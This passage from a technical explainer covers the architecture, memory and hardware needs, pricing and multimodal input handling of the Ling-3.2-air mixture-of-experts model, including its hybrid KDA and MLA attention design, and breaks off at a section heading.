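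FP8 also has a narrow range, so very large and very small numbers do not fit. In Ling 2.0, Ant divided each matrix into blocks of 128 by 128 parameters and stored a separate scale for each block. It trained those models in FP8 from the start, and after 900 billion tokens the accuracy was within 0.25% of training in BF16. This is good evidence that FP8 does little harm in ordinary prediction, but weaker evidence about agents, which can take hundreds of steps and may go wrong because of one bad choice.

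Local Model Watch reports a file size of 120.4 gigabytes and an average of 8.08 bits per parameter. These figures match a count of 127.9 billion parameters only if a gigabyte is 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, as is common for computer memory. The file is about 129 decimal gigabytes, the unit disk makers use. The extra 0.08 bits suggest that Ant kept around 1% of the parameters in 16-bit form, enough to cover the input and output tables and the vision encoder. Developers often leave such parts uncompressed because errors there do more damage.

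The site estimates that running the model takes 144.5 gigabytes of memory, using a rule of thumb that adds 20% to the file size for working data. The actual figure depends on how many requests the server handles at once and how long they are.

### Four processors, or one desktop

Some processors, such as AMD's MI300X with 192 gigabytes, have enough memory to hold the whole model. Nvidia's H200, with 141 gigabytes, falls slightly short of the estimate. The SGLang command uses four processors. Each holds a quarter of every large matrix, computes its share of the result and exchanges it with the others.

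Four H200s are more than the weights alone require. Ant recommended four processors with 141 gigabytes each, or eight with 80, for the September model, whose parameters were in 16-bit form and took up twice as much space. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes together, so Ling-3.2-air would leave over 400 free for long inputs and many simultaneous users. A team that needs only short inputs for a few people could probably manage with two.

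Others will want to run the model on a single machine, which means compressing it further. GGUF files often store parameters in about 4.5 bits on average. At that rate, Ling-3.2-air would take up about 67 gigabytes and fit on a desktop computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory. On release day, Local Model Watch found the model's architecture on the list of those supported by llama.cpp, the main program for GGUF files, but not on the list for MLX, Apple's equivalent. Versions compressed this much lose some accuracy, and Ant's benchmark scores do not cover them.

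A mixture of experts suits a desktop computer with a modest graphics card better than a dense model does. The card can hold attention, the shared experts and the other parts that every token needs, while the 512 experts in each layer stay in the computer's ordinary memory. Each token then needs about 1.9 billion parameters from this slower memory, or roughly 1 gigabyte at 4.5 bits each. Memory that delivers 80 gigabytes a second could supply enough for about 75 tokens a second. Actual speeds would be lower, but a dense model of the same total size would manage only about one token a second.

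### Speculative decoding

The extra prediction layer can also speed up text generation through speculative decoding. A model normally has to finish one token before it can start the next. In speculative decoding, the small extra layer predicts a few tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token, and continues from there. The rule for accepting tokens preserves the main model's probabilities, so the quality of the text stays the same.

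For the July text model, Ant suggested guessing three tokens at a time. If each guess had an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass would produce on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2.95 tokens,

compared with one token without guessing. The gain in speed is smaller than this in a mixture of experts. Four tokens in one pass may need up to 32 different experts per layer instead of eight, so the processor has to read more parameters. Speculative decoding helps most with predictable text, such as code with many repeated names.

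### What Ant charges

Ant had not published a price for Ling-3.2-air by the day before its release, when Ling's *Pricing* listed three language models. The closest guide is Ling-3.0-flash-VL, which has the same number of active parameters. The prices are in yuan per million tokens, with temporary discounts in brackets:

| Model | Input | Output | Input read from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-flash | 0.50 (0.14) | 1.50 (0.42) | 0.10 (0.028) |
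| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | 0.50 (0.14) | 1.50 (0.42) | 0.10 (0.028) |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 2.00 (0.50) | 6.00 (1.50) | 0.40 (0.10) |

The cache price applies to text that the service has already processed and kept, such as the earlier part of a conversation. It matters a great deal for agents, which send their whole history again in every round. Suppose an agent works for 100 rounds and each round adds 1,000 tokens to its history, 800 from tools and 200 that the model writes. At the full price of Ling-3.0-flash-VL, the new input costs 0.04 yuan and the output 0.03. The resent history adds up to nearly 5 million tokens, which cost about 0.50 yuan from the cache and would cost 2.50 without it. The whole job costs about 0.57 yuan, or eight US cents.

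Ling-3.1-flash costs four times as much as the smaller models. It has about four and a half times as many total parameters and nearly five times as many active ones, so its price is roughly in line with both. The prices do not show whether memory or computation matters more to Ant's costs, and a company may sell below cost to attract customers.

On OpenRouter, the full price of Ling-3.0-flash-VL is $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.22 per million output tokens. If four large processors rented for $10 an hour, they would have to generate more than 12,000 tokens a second to match the 45 million output tokens that $10 buys on OpenRouter. A company that needs fewer tokens than that would need another reason to run the model itself, such as keeping its data private.

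### Evidence from Ant's scaling studies

Ant chose such a sparse design after testing the idea on smaller models. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to find out how much computation a mixture of experts saves. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the computation a dense model needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the computation the mixture of experts needs, so a leverage of 2 means that the mixture of experts needs half as much.

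In the main experiment, the team kept the computation per token fixed and varied the total number of experts. The share of experts used for each token ranged from 100%, which is a dense model, down to 0.8%. At every training budget, the models predicted text better as this share fell, and the improvement grew with the budget.

A second experiment varied the size of the experts, replacing a few large ones with many small ones while keeping the amount of computation the same. Intermediate sizes gave the best results, with G between about 8 and 12, where G is twice the length of the list of numbers representing a token, divided by the width of an expert. In a third experiment, using one shared expert worked best for large models.

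Tian and colleagues combined the results in a formula for the leverage:

leverage = (A + 0.0163)<sup>p</sup>, with p = 1.23 − 0.0761 log<sub>10</sub> C + 0.0167 (log<sub>2</sub> G)<sup>2</sup> − 0.117 log<sub>2</sub> G

A is the share of experts in use, and C is the number of operations in training. The logarithms use the bases that reproduce the study's predictions. Ling-3.2-air uses 9 of 513 experts, so A is 1.75%, half the 3.5% of Ling 2.0. Its G is 6.7, slightly coarser than the study recommends. For a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the formula gives a leverage of about 8.7 for Ling-3.2-air and 6.8 for Ling 2.0. The latter is close to the "over 7" that Ant reports for the Ling 2.0 models. Doubling the number of experts thus seems to have improved efficiency, but by much less than a factor of two.

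The team tested the formula by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The other, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion parameters in total but used only 0.85 billion per token, about a seventh as many as the dense model. By the end of training, the two models predicted text almost equally well. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on 34 benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0.

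Ling-mini-beta's small lead in that average deserves little weight. About a third of it comes from one coding test, HumanEval-Plus, on which Ling-mini-beta led by 16 points. HumanEval-Plus uses the same problems as HumanEval but checks the answers more strictly, yet both models scored higher on it than on HumanEval, so the team may have run the two tests differently. The dense model was far better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, scoring 48.0 to Ling-mini-beta's 35.7. A tie is still impressive for Ling-mini-beta, which does a seventh of the computation, though it needs nearly three times the memory.

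Leverage doesn't account for that, because the study counts only arithmetic operations. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that real running times also depend on hardware and software, and that they tested each design choice separately and may have missed interactions between them. Earlier researchers were less optimistic about mixtures of experts. One group concluded in 2022 that their advantage fades in larger models. Tian's team attributes this finding to training every model on the same amount of data, which leaves the sparse ones undertrained. Another group found that the gains fall off sharply beyond 256 experts. Ling-3.2-air has 512 in each layer.

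*Every Activation Boosted* reports that Ling-flash-2.0, one of the larger Ling 2.0 models, has 6.1 billion active parameters and matches or beats dense models of up to 40 billion. This offers some support at a more realistic scale, but other developers trained those dense models on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts. Training Ling-3.2-air probably took about a hundred times the 10<sup>22</sup> operations in the example, and Ant has not published a dense model to compare it with.

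## Linear attention and long inputs

The experts process each token separately, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In most language models, attention becomes the largest use of computing resources when the input is long. To limit this, Ling-3.2-air uses two kinds of attention. In 35 of its 42 layers it keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, and in the other seven it keeps a compressed record of every token.

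### Softmax attention and its cost

The standard form is softmax attention. Each attention head multiplies a token's list of numbers by three matrices, which gives three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. The key works like a label for the token, and the value holds the information to pass on. The head compares the query of the current token with the keys of all the tokens so far, and takes most from the values whose keys match best:

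a<sub>t,i</sub> = exp(q<sub>t</sub>·k<sub>i</sub> / √d) / (sum of exp(q<sub>t</sub>·k<sub>j</sub> / √d) over all j up to t)

o<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>t,1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>t,2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>t,t</sub>v<sub>t</sub>

Here q·k is the dot product, found by multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and d is the length of each list, typically 128. The exponential makes every score positive and exaggerates the differences, and dividing by their total makes the weights add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

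Standard attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so an input of N tokens needs about N²/2 comparisons per head in each layer. That is 34 million comparisons for 8,192 tokens and 34 billion for 262,144 tokens, so an input 32 times as long needs 1,024 times as many. The model also has to keep the key and value of every token, because any later token may need them. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the input, and the model reads all of it for each token it writes.

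### From a growing store to a fixed-size matrix

Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division, so that the output is simply the sum of (q<sub>t</sub>·k<sub>i</sub>)v<sub>i</sub> over the tokens so far. The query is now a common factor, and the head can add up everything else in advance:

S<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t−1</sub> + k<sub>t</sub>v<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>, o<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>q<sub>t</sub>

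k<sub>t</sub>v<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup> is a grid of the products of each number in the key with each number in the value. The state S is the sum of these grids. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 128 rows and 128 columns, whether the head has processed ten tokens or a million. Each new token takes the same amount of work as the last. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut because its exponential combines each key with a particular query before the sum.

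The simple version can only add to what it has stored, so if a text gives one value for a key and later a different one, the head reads back the sum of the two. Different keys also interfere with each other when they overlap. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which compares such designs, calls this interference their central failure.

The delta rule partly solves the problem. Before writing, the head reads what the state already holds under the new key, r = S<sub>t−1</sub><sup>T</sup>k<sub>t</sub>, and writes only the difference:

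S<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub>(v<sub>t</sub> − r)<sup>T</sup>

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If the key has length 1, reading with that key after the update gives (1 − β)r + βv, so at β = 1 the new value v completely replaces the old value r.

This corrects a value only when the same key, or a similar one, comes up again. Information that the text never returns to stays in the state and interferes with everything else, so later designs also let the state fade. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used one, multiplies the whole state of a head by a single number at each token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the design in Ling-3.2-air, has a separate number for each row. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced it at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. The full update is

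S<sub>t</sub> = (I − β<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>) Diag(α<sub>t</sub>) S<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub>v<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>

Diag(α<sub>t</sub>) multiplies each row of the state by its own factor between 0 and 1. The rest is the delta rule rearranged, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The head computes α and β from the current token, so it can learn to clear some rows when a topic ends and keep others.

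### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the state is a pair of numbers. An agent reads a log in which key A = (0.6, 0.8) stands for the number of failing tests and key B = (1, 0) for the number of open files. The entries are, in order, ten failing tests, two open files and five failing tests.

| Token | α | β | State after fading | Value read under the key | State after writing |
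|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (6, 8) |
| B = 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | (6, 4) | 6 | (2, 4) |
| A = 5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (2, 4) | 4.4 | (2.18, 4.24) |

After the first token, reading with A gives the correct value, 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. The second token halves the second row. Reading with B then gives 6, even though open files have not yet appeared in the log, because the two keys overlap and the result includes part of A's value. The delta rule subtracts 4 in the direction of B, so that reading with B gives the correct value, 2.

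However, the correction damages A. Its reading has dropped from 10 to 4.4, with 3.2 lost to fading and 2.4 to the write under B. The third token moves the reading halfway from 4.4 to 5, so it ends at 4.7. Plain linear attention would give 16.2, which is both values for A plus a leak of 1.2 from B.

Updating the state one token at a time would be slow on graphics processors, which work best on large blocks of numbers. Zhang and colleagues therefore rearranged the calculation so that the model processes an input in chunks and does most of the work within each chunk in parallel. When the model writes an answer, it has only one new token at a time, so it uses the original one-token update.

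### What a fixed-size state loses

Two keys do not interfere if they are perpendicular, that is, if their dot product is zero. A 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an article on a later Moonshot model, explains that beyond that number a head can manage the interference but cannot eliminate it. Ling-3.2-air's context window holds 262,144 tokens.

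Fading creates another limit. A row that keeps 99% of its contents at each token loses half of them in 69 tokens. To keep half of something across the whole window, it would have to keep an average of about 99.9997% at each token. A head can learn to fade that slowly, but then it also keeps nearly everything else.

A linear layer is therefore good at keeping a running summary and poor at retrieving an exact detail, such as an error code from 200,000 tokens earlier. *Kimi Linear* tests this weakness with small two-layer models. The three tasks were to repeat a random sequence backwards, recall which value went with which key, and track 64 stacks of items as they changed. KDA was the most accurate of three linear designs at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, which fades its state but has no delta rule, failed all three tasks. In these tests KDA used its limited space better than the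 other two designs, but the inputs were less than 1% as long as Ling-3.2-air's window.

KDA is also limited in the changes it can follow. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), which lists inclusionAI among the developers using KDA, points out that KDA's update can shrink or overwrite the contents of the state but cannot rotate them. Rotation helps with tasks such as counting in cycles. Allowing the row factors to be negative and β to go up to 2 made rotation possible and improved results on artificial tracking tasks. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the change made little difference, and both versions did better than a model with softmax attention throughout.

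### How latent attention compresses its record

The seven other layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that uses less memory. For each token, an MLA layer computes and stores one short list of numbers, the latent c, instead of separate keys and values for all 32 heads. Each head has its own matrices for turning the latent into a key and a value, so the heads can still attend to different things.

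The layer does not have to rebuild the keys when it uses them. If a head's key is Wc, then

q·(Wc) = (W<sup>T</sup>q)·c

and the layer can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored latents. The same kind of rearrangement works for the values. MLA still makes a comparison for every earlier token, and each comparison in this form involves longer lists than in ordinary attention. It saves memory at the price of some arithmetic.

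Besides the latent, the layer stores some numbers that represent the token's position. *0007 ling3 config extension*, a configuration for a smaller Ling 3 model with 24 layers, uses 512 numbers for the latent and 64 for the position. Each head's key and value have 128 numbers each, not counting the position part. Ordinary attention with 32 heads of this size would store 32 × 128 × 2 = 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, while MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576, about a fourteenth as many.

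Ant calls its version "gated MLA". A gate usually multiplies each number in the output of attention by a factor between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token. Without a gate, a head must always draw on some token, because its softmax weights add up to 1. When no token is relevant, heads often learn to put their weight on the first one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest value inside the network from about 1,053 to about 94. A similar drop in the largest value may also help Ling-3.2-air, since extreme values are harder to handle in an eight-bit format.

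### Why five to one

The two kinds of layer make up for each other's weaknesses. The MLA layers can look up individual tokens, and the KDA layers do most of the remaining processing with little computation. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image generators with the same two kinds of layer, cites a theoretical result that alternating linear and full attention can solve problems that neither can solve alone, with linear attention tracking a changing situation and full attention providing recall.

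Ling-3.2-air has five KDA layers for every MLA layer, as in the September model. Most comparable models use more full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 69 linear layers and 23 full ones, a ratio of three to one, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost the same ratio, with 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers.

Moonshot chose a ratio of three to one after training small models with different mixtures and comparing their perplexity on unfamiliar text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

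| KDA layers per MLA layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (MLA only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Moonshot did not test five to one, which would presumably fall between 5.65 and 5.70. That loss looks negligible, but the models had only 653 million active parameters and trained on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about long inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) also found that the ratio mainly affects recall and barely changes how well a model predicts ordinary text. A mixture with too little full attention could therefore do well on perplexity and still lose details in a long document.

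Ant has varied the ratio of linear to full attention layers with model size. An earlier hybrid series used seven linear layers per full layer in a model of 104 billion parameters and four in one of 16 billion. Ling-3.0-tiny uses three. Before adopting KDA, Ant had also combined MLA with an older type of linear attention, Lightning, in the large Ring-2.6-1T, according to SGLang's *Ring 2.6 1T*. Ant has not published a comparison of ratios for the 124-billion size.

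Some hybrids replace all full attention with sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) tests this design with five linear layers per window layer and a window of 2,048 tokens. Memory use stops growing once the window is full, but information from tokens outside the window is kept only in the linear layers' fixed-size states. In Ling-3.2-air, the seven MLA layers can attend as far back as the first token.

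### The saving at 262,144 tokens

The dimensions of the smaller Ling 3 model allow an estimate for Ling-3.2-air. They probably carry over, because Ant's settings for Ling-3.0-flash-VL apply position codes to half of each head, which matches 64 numbers out of 128. At two bytes per number, an MLA layer stores

(512 + 64) × 2 = 1,152 bytes per token,

or 0.30 gigabytes for 262,144 tokens. Seven such layers take 2.1 gigabytes, and 42 would take 12.7.

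The KDA layers add a fixed amount of memory. Each layer has 32 heads, and each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, so the 35 layers hold 18.4 million numbers. These take up 73 megabytes at four bytes per number, the precision implied by SGLang's figures for Kimi K3.

| Design | Memory for one full-length input |
|---|---|
| 42 layers of ordinary attention | 180 GB |
| 42 layers of MLA | 12.7 GB |
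| 35 KDA layers and 7 MLA layers | 2.2 GB |

Compression thus saves more memory than linear attention, at least in absolute terms. Switching from ordinary attention to MLA cuts memory by a factor of 14, and replacing most of the MLA layers with KDA cuts it by almost another factor of six. But a KDA layer's states take as much memory as an MLA layer's record of about 1,800 tokens, so a short question needs more memory in the hybrid than with MLA alone.

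The saving lets a server handle more users at once. When a serving program splits the model over four processors, each processor normally needs its own copy of the MLA record, since every head uses it. If each processor has 90 gigabytes free after loading its share of the weights, the server has room for about 42 full-length inputs, compared with seven if every layer used MLA.

The hybrid design also improves speed. To write one token for a single user, the processors read about 5 gigabytes of active parameters and then the stored record. At the full window, the total is roughly 7 gigabytes for the hybrid and 18 for a model with 42 MLA layers, so the hybrid could be up to about two and a half times as fast. The advantage grows with more users, because they share the weight reads but each has a separate record.

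KDA makes it harder for a server to reuse the history that an agent resends in every round. An MLA record is easy to reuse because new tokens only add to the end, but each new token changes the whole KDA state, so the server cannot recover an earlier state from a later one. SGLang handles this by saving occasional copies of the states and giving each request its own copy to modify. For Ling-3.2-air, one saved copy takes up as much memory as the MLA record of about 9,000 tokens. Saving one every few hundred tokens would therefore use too much memory, so the server may have to reprocess some text when an agent returns to an earlier point in its work.

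### How hybrids compare with full attention

In the most careful published test of this design, Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One used MLA in every layer. The other two had three linear layers for each MLA layer, using Gated DeltaNet in one model and KDA in the other, Kimi Linear.

Kimi Linear usually scored highest on short inputs. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 51.0, against 47.2 for the full-attention model. After the same fine-tuning on instructions, the scores were closer, at 67.4 and 65.7, and full attention was slightly ahead on EvalPlus, one of the coding tests. Kimi Linear also improved faster when the team trained both models to solve mathematics problems by trial and error.

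The results on inputs of up to 128K tokens matter more here. *Kimi Linear* reports eight scores for each model, and includes a fourth model with KDA and rotary position codes, which mark where each token stands, in its MLA layers:

| Model | RULER | MRCR | LongBench V2 | Frames | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA in every layer | 81.3 | 22.6 | 36.1 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet and MLA | 80.5 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
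| KDA and MLA, with position codes | 78.8 | 22.0 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 |
| KDA and MLA, no position codes (Kimi Linear) | 84.3 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 58.8 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear beat full attention by 7.0 points on MRCR and 3.0 on RULER, which test whether a model can find particular items in a long text. It also led by 5.5 points on RepoQA, a test on code repositories. Full attention was better on LongBench V2 and Frames, where the model has to reason about what it finds.

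Ling-3.2-air seems closer to the third model than to the fourth, because it has the same architecture as the September model, and Ant's settings for that model include rotary position codes. In Moonshot's test, the hybrid with these codes averaged 0.4 points less than full attention. That difference is too small to mean much, but the hybrid's clear lead disappeared. Ling-3.2-air also has a smaller share of full attention than any model in the table. Moonshot's experiment is therefore good evidence that a design like Ant's can roughly match full attention, but poor evidence that it does better.

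The speed results carry over more easily, since they depend on how many caches grow with the input, not on what the model has learned. Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less cache than the full-attention model and generates up to six times as many tokens per second at a length of one million tokens. It reads inputs 2.3 times as fast at 512K tokens and 2.9 times as fast at one million. Between 4K and 16K, the two models are about equally fast.

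Later work supports the choice of KDA over Gated DeltaNet, its closest alternative. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter language model, describes experiments in which KDA replaced Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 points and MMLU-Pro scores by 5. The experiments compared two forms of linear attention, so they are not evidence against full attention.

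MiniMax, another Chinese developer, returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025 after finding that an earlier hybrid matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse on multi-step reasoning. That hybrid used Lightning attention, which has no delta rule, so KDA may not have the same problem. Still, standard benchmarks can miss this kind of weakness, which is a concern for a model intended for agents.

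Moonshot trusted KDA enough to use it in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a window of a million tokens. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that Moonshot published benchmark scores for K3 but not measurements of where its attention goes, so it is hard to tell how much the new layers contribute.

### A window of 256K, not a million

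Ling-3.2-air has the same 256K-token window as its predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL. Ant's page for that model first listed a window of one million tokens, and Ant later changed the figure to 256K.

According to SGLang's guide, the predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, has a native window of 128K (131,072 tokens), which a method called YaRN doubles to 256K. The native limit comes from the position codes in the MLA layers. Softmax attention by itself ignores word order, so the model rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The comparison between two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles, and hence on the distance between them. KDA layers don't need these codes, because older information has passed through more updates and faded more.

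Each pair rotates at its own speed. With Ant's settings, the fastest makes a full turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 23 million. Within 131,072 tokens, the slow pairs never complete a turn. On longer inputs, they reach angles that may never have occurred in training, which can make attention unreliable.

To double the window, YaRN halves the speed of these pairs, so a distance of 262,144 tokens produces the angle that 131,072 produced before. It leaves the fast pairs unchanged, because they distinguish neighbouring words and have already turned through every angle many times. With YaRN's usual thresholds, 14 of the 32 pairs would keep their speed, 11 would turn at half speed and seven would fall in between. YaRN also sharpens the attention weights slightly, to compensate for spreading them over more tokens.

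The launch command for Ling-3.0-flash-VL includes these settings. The command that Local Model Watch reproduces for Ling-3.2-air sets a 262,144-token window without them. Ant has probably moved the settings into the model's configuration file, though it may instead have trained the new model to use the longer window directly. Ant had already trained the text model underlying the September release in stages at 8K, 32K and 256K tokens.

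A model may accept an input that fills its context window but use information near the limit badly. None of the individual scores that IT之家 and Local Model Watch report for Ling-3.2-air comes from a test of recall in long text. When Ant tested its July text model on web research, it did not rely on the whole window. It had the model summarize its history at 64K tokens, discard the original and continue from the summary. A team with long-running agents could compare this method on Ling-3.2-air with letting the history grow to 256K.

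## How the model takes in images and video

Ling-3.2-air converts an image into tokens and processes them in the same layers as text. A separate network, the vision encoder, does most of the conversion. The details below come from documentation for Ling-3.0-flash-VL, which has the same architecture, so they probably apply to Ling-3.2-air too.

### From pixels to tokens

The encoder is a vision transformer, a network with attention layers like those of a language model but designed for images. It cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The encoder turns these into one list per patch and passes all the lists through 27 layers. In a vision transformer, each patch normally draws on all the others, whereas a text token can draw only on earlier tokens. This lets the encoder distinguish a plain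 white patch on a button from one in the margin of a page.

SGLang's guide gives the encoder's size as 0.4 billion parameters, which confirms the earlier estimate. The model then merges each two-by-two group of neighbouring patches, so one token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A small two-layer network called the projector converts each merged patch's list of numbers into a list of 2,560, the length the language model uses for a text token. During training, the projector learns to produce lists that the language model can use alongside those for words.

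The resulting visual tokens join the text tokens and pass through the model's 42 layers of attention and experts. They are not part of the model's vocabulary, in which each token has its own fixed starting list of numbers. The encoder instead computes a new list for every block of every image. Because the model can only output tokens from its vocabulary, it can describe images but not generate them.

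Many older encoders resized every image to a small square, often 224 or 336 pixels on each side, which squashed a tall page and made its print unreadable. Ant's encoder accepts any resolution, as 杨 reports. It keeps the image's proportions and produces more tokens for a larger image, up to a limit of 4,194,304 pixels. The software shrinks anything larger. Rounding each side to a whole number of blocks gives these counts:

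| Image | Size in pixels | Blocks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone screenshot | 390 × 844 | 12 × 26 | 312 |
| Computer screen | 1280 × 720 | 40 × 22 | 880 |
| A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch | 1240 × 1754 | 39 × 55 | 2,145 |
| A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch | 2480 × 3508, then shrunk | 53 × 76 | 4,028 |

The figure for the computer screen matches SGLang's. A page of 500 words takes about 670 tokens as text and roughly three times as many as a scan at 150 dots per inch, but the scan keeps the tables, charts and layout, which plain text often loses. 122 such scans would fill the context window. Scanning at 300 dots per inch doubles the token count but not the sharpness, because the software shrinks the page to the equivalent of about 208 dots per inch.

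### Video, and positions in space and time

For a video, the software picks out frames at intervals and groups them in pairs. Each pair produces as many tokens as a single image, which halves the cost. SGLang's guide does not give the sampling rate, but two frames a second is common. At that rate, each second of video makes one pair, and a ten-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels costs

10 × 880 = 8,800 tokens.

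A clip of just under five minutes would fill the context window. Halving the width and height of the frames would make room for about 20 minutes, but fine detail would be lost. The sample clip in SGLang's guide takes up 4,224 tokens. The model doesn't process sound, so a user who wants a summary of a recorded lecture should supply a transcript as well. It can also miss anything that happens between two sampled frames.

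The model needs to know where each visual token belongs. Ordinary position codes number the tokens in a single line, so in an image 40 blocks wide, a block and the one directly below it are 40 places apart. According to inclusionAI, the September model uses VideoRoPE, which gives each token three positions instead: one in time and two in space. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRoPE*, define them as follows for the block in column w and row h of frame n:

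t = T + δn, x = t + w − W/2, y = t + h − H/2

T is the number of text tokens before the video, W and H are the width and height of the frame in blocks, and δ sets the spacing between frames. If 100 text tokens come before a video whose frames are 40 by 22 blocks, and δ is 2, then t is 106 in frame 3. The centre block has the position (106, 106, 106), and the top left block has (106, 86, 95). The three positions of a text token are equal, so text and video follow on from one another.

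The model applies these positions by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, as it does for text, but the angle depends on t for some pairs, x for others and y for the rest. An earlier method, M-RoPE, used the fastest-turning pairs for time. These pairs soon complete a full turn, so frames that are far apart can appear to be at the same moment. VideoRoPE uses the slowest pairs for time and faster ones for space, where distances are short.

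To test this, Wei and colleagues trained versions of the same model, with about 7 billion parameters, using different position codes and about 1.3 million questions about videos. They then hid an image in a long video and asked each version about it. Accuracy was 91% with VideoRoPE, 79% with M-RoPE and 32% with ordinary codes. Adding similar-looking images as decoys lowered the scores to 87%, 75% and 30%. On LongVideoBench, a set of questions about videos of up to an hour, ordinary codes scored slightly higher than VideoRoPE at 8,000 tokens (55.0 against 54.5), but VideoRoPE scored higher at 64,000 tokens (57.3 against 54.0).

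The benefit may be smaller in Ling-3.2-air. Wei and colleagues used a model with softmax attention in every layer, whereas only seven of Ling-3.2-air's layers need position codes. The other 35 process the blocks one at a time and rely on the vision encoder, or on those seven layers, for information about how the blocks are arranged in the picture.

With VideoRoPE, the 8,800 tokens in the ten-second example advance the time position by only 20 steps, if each pair counts as one frame. A long video could therefore fill the context window without coming near the 131,072 positions that the September model handles without YaRN.

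### What "native multimodal" means

A developer can add vision to a finished text model with little compute by attaching an encoder and training only the projector. The language model's weights stay the same, so its answers to text questions do not change. But the language model learns nothing from images, and can use only the visual information that the projector converts into a form it can already process. In joint training, which Ant calls "native multimodal", errors on visual tasks also change the language model's weights.

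Some researchers use "native" more strictly. *From Pixels to Words* (2025) contrasts the usual modular design, which joins an encoder, a projector and a language model, with a single network that learns to process images from scratch. By this standard, Ling-3.2-air is not native. vLLM's guide describes its predecessor as the language network of Ling-3.0-flash combined with a vision encoder and a projector. The encoder may be based on SigLIP-So400m, which Google trained and released, since both have 27 layers and 0.4 billion parameters.

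Ant's looser definition is harder to check. Ant built the September model on the text-only Ling-3.0-flash, so the newer model cannot have learned from images from the beginning. It is unclear whether Ant started from the finished July model or an earlier checkpoint, and how much of the training came after Ant added images. Ant released the two models less than seven weeks apart, but it could have begun work on the visual one well before July.

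The language weights almost certainly changed, since the new model scored differently on text tests. Ant has released both sets of weights, so anyone can compare them to see how much they changed. "Native" is a fair description if it means that the language model itself has learned from images, but misleading if it suggests that Ant trained a new model on text and images together from the start. Ant could have trained Ling-3.2-air that way, but it more likely started from the September model, which could already process images.

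Ant's Ming models handle more kinds of input and output than Ling-3.2-air. inclusionAI's *Ming-Lite-Omni* (2025) describes a model that accepts text, images, video and sound, and produces text, speech and images. The model has a separate encoder for each kind of input and additional components that generate sound and pictures. Its language model, derived from Ling-lite, has separate routers for different kinds of token, so it can choose experts differently for speech and text. Hugging Face labels several early models in inclusionAI's *Ming* collection "any-to-any". Ling-3.2-air accepts text, images and video but produces only text, so a user who needs narration or illustrations has to pair it with another model.

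### Did training on images improve the text model?

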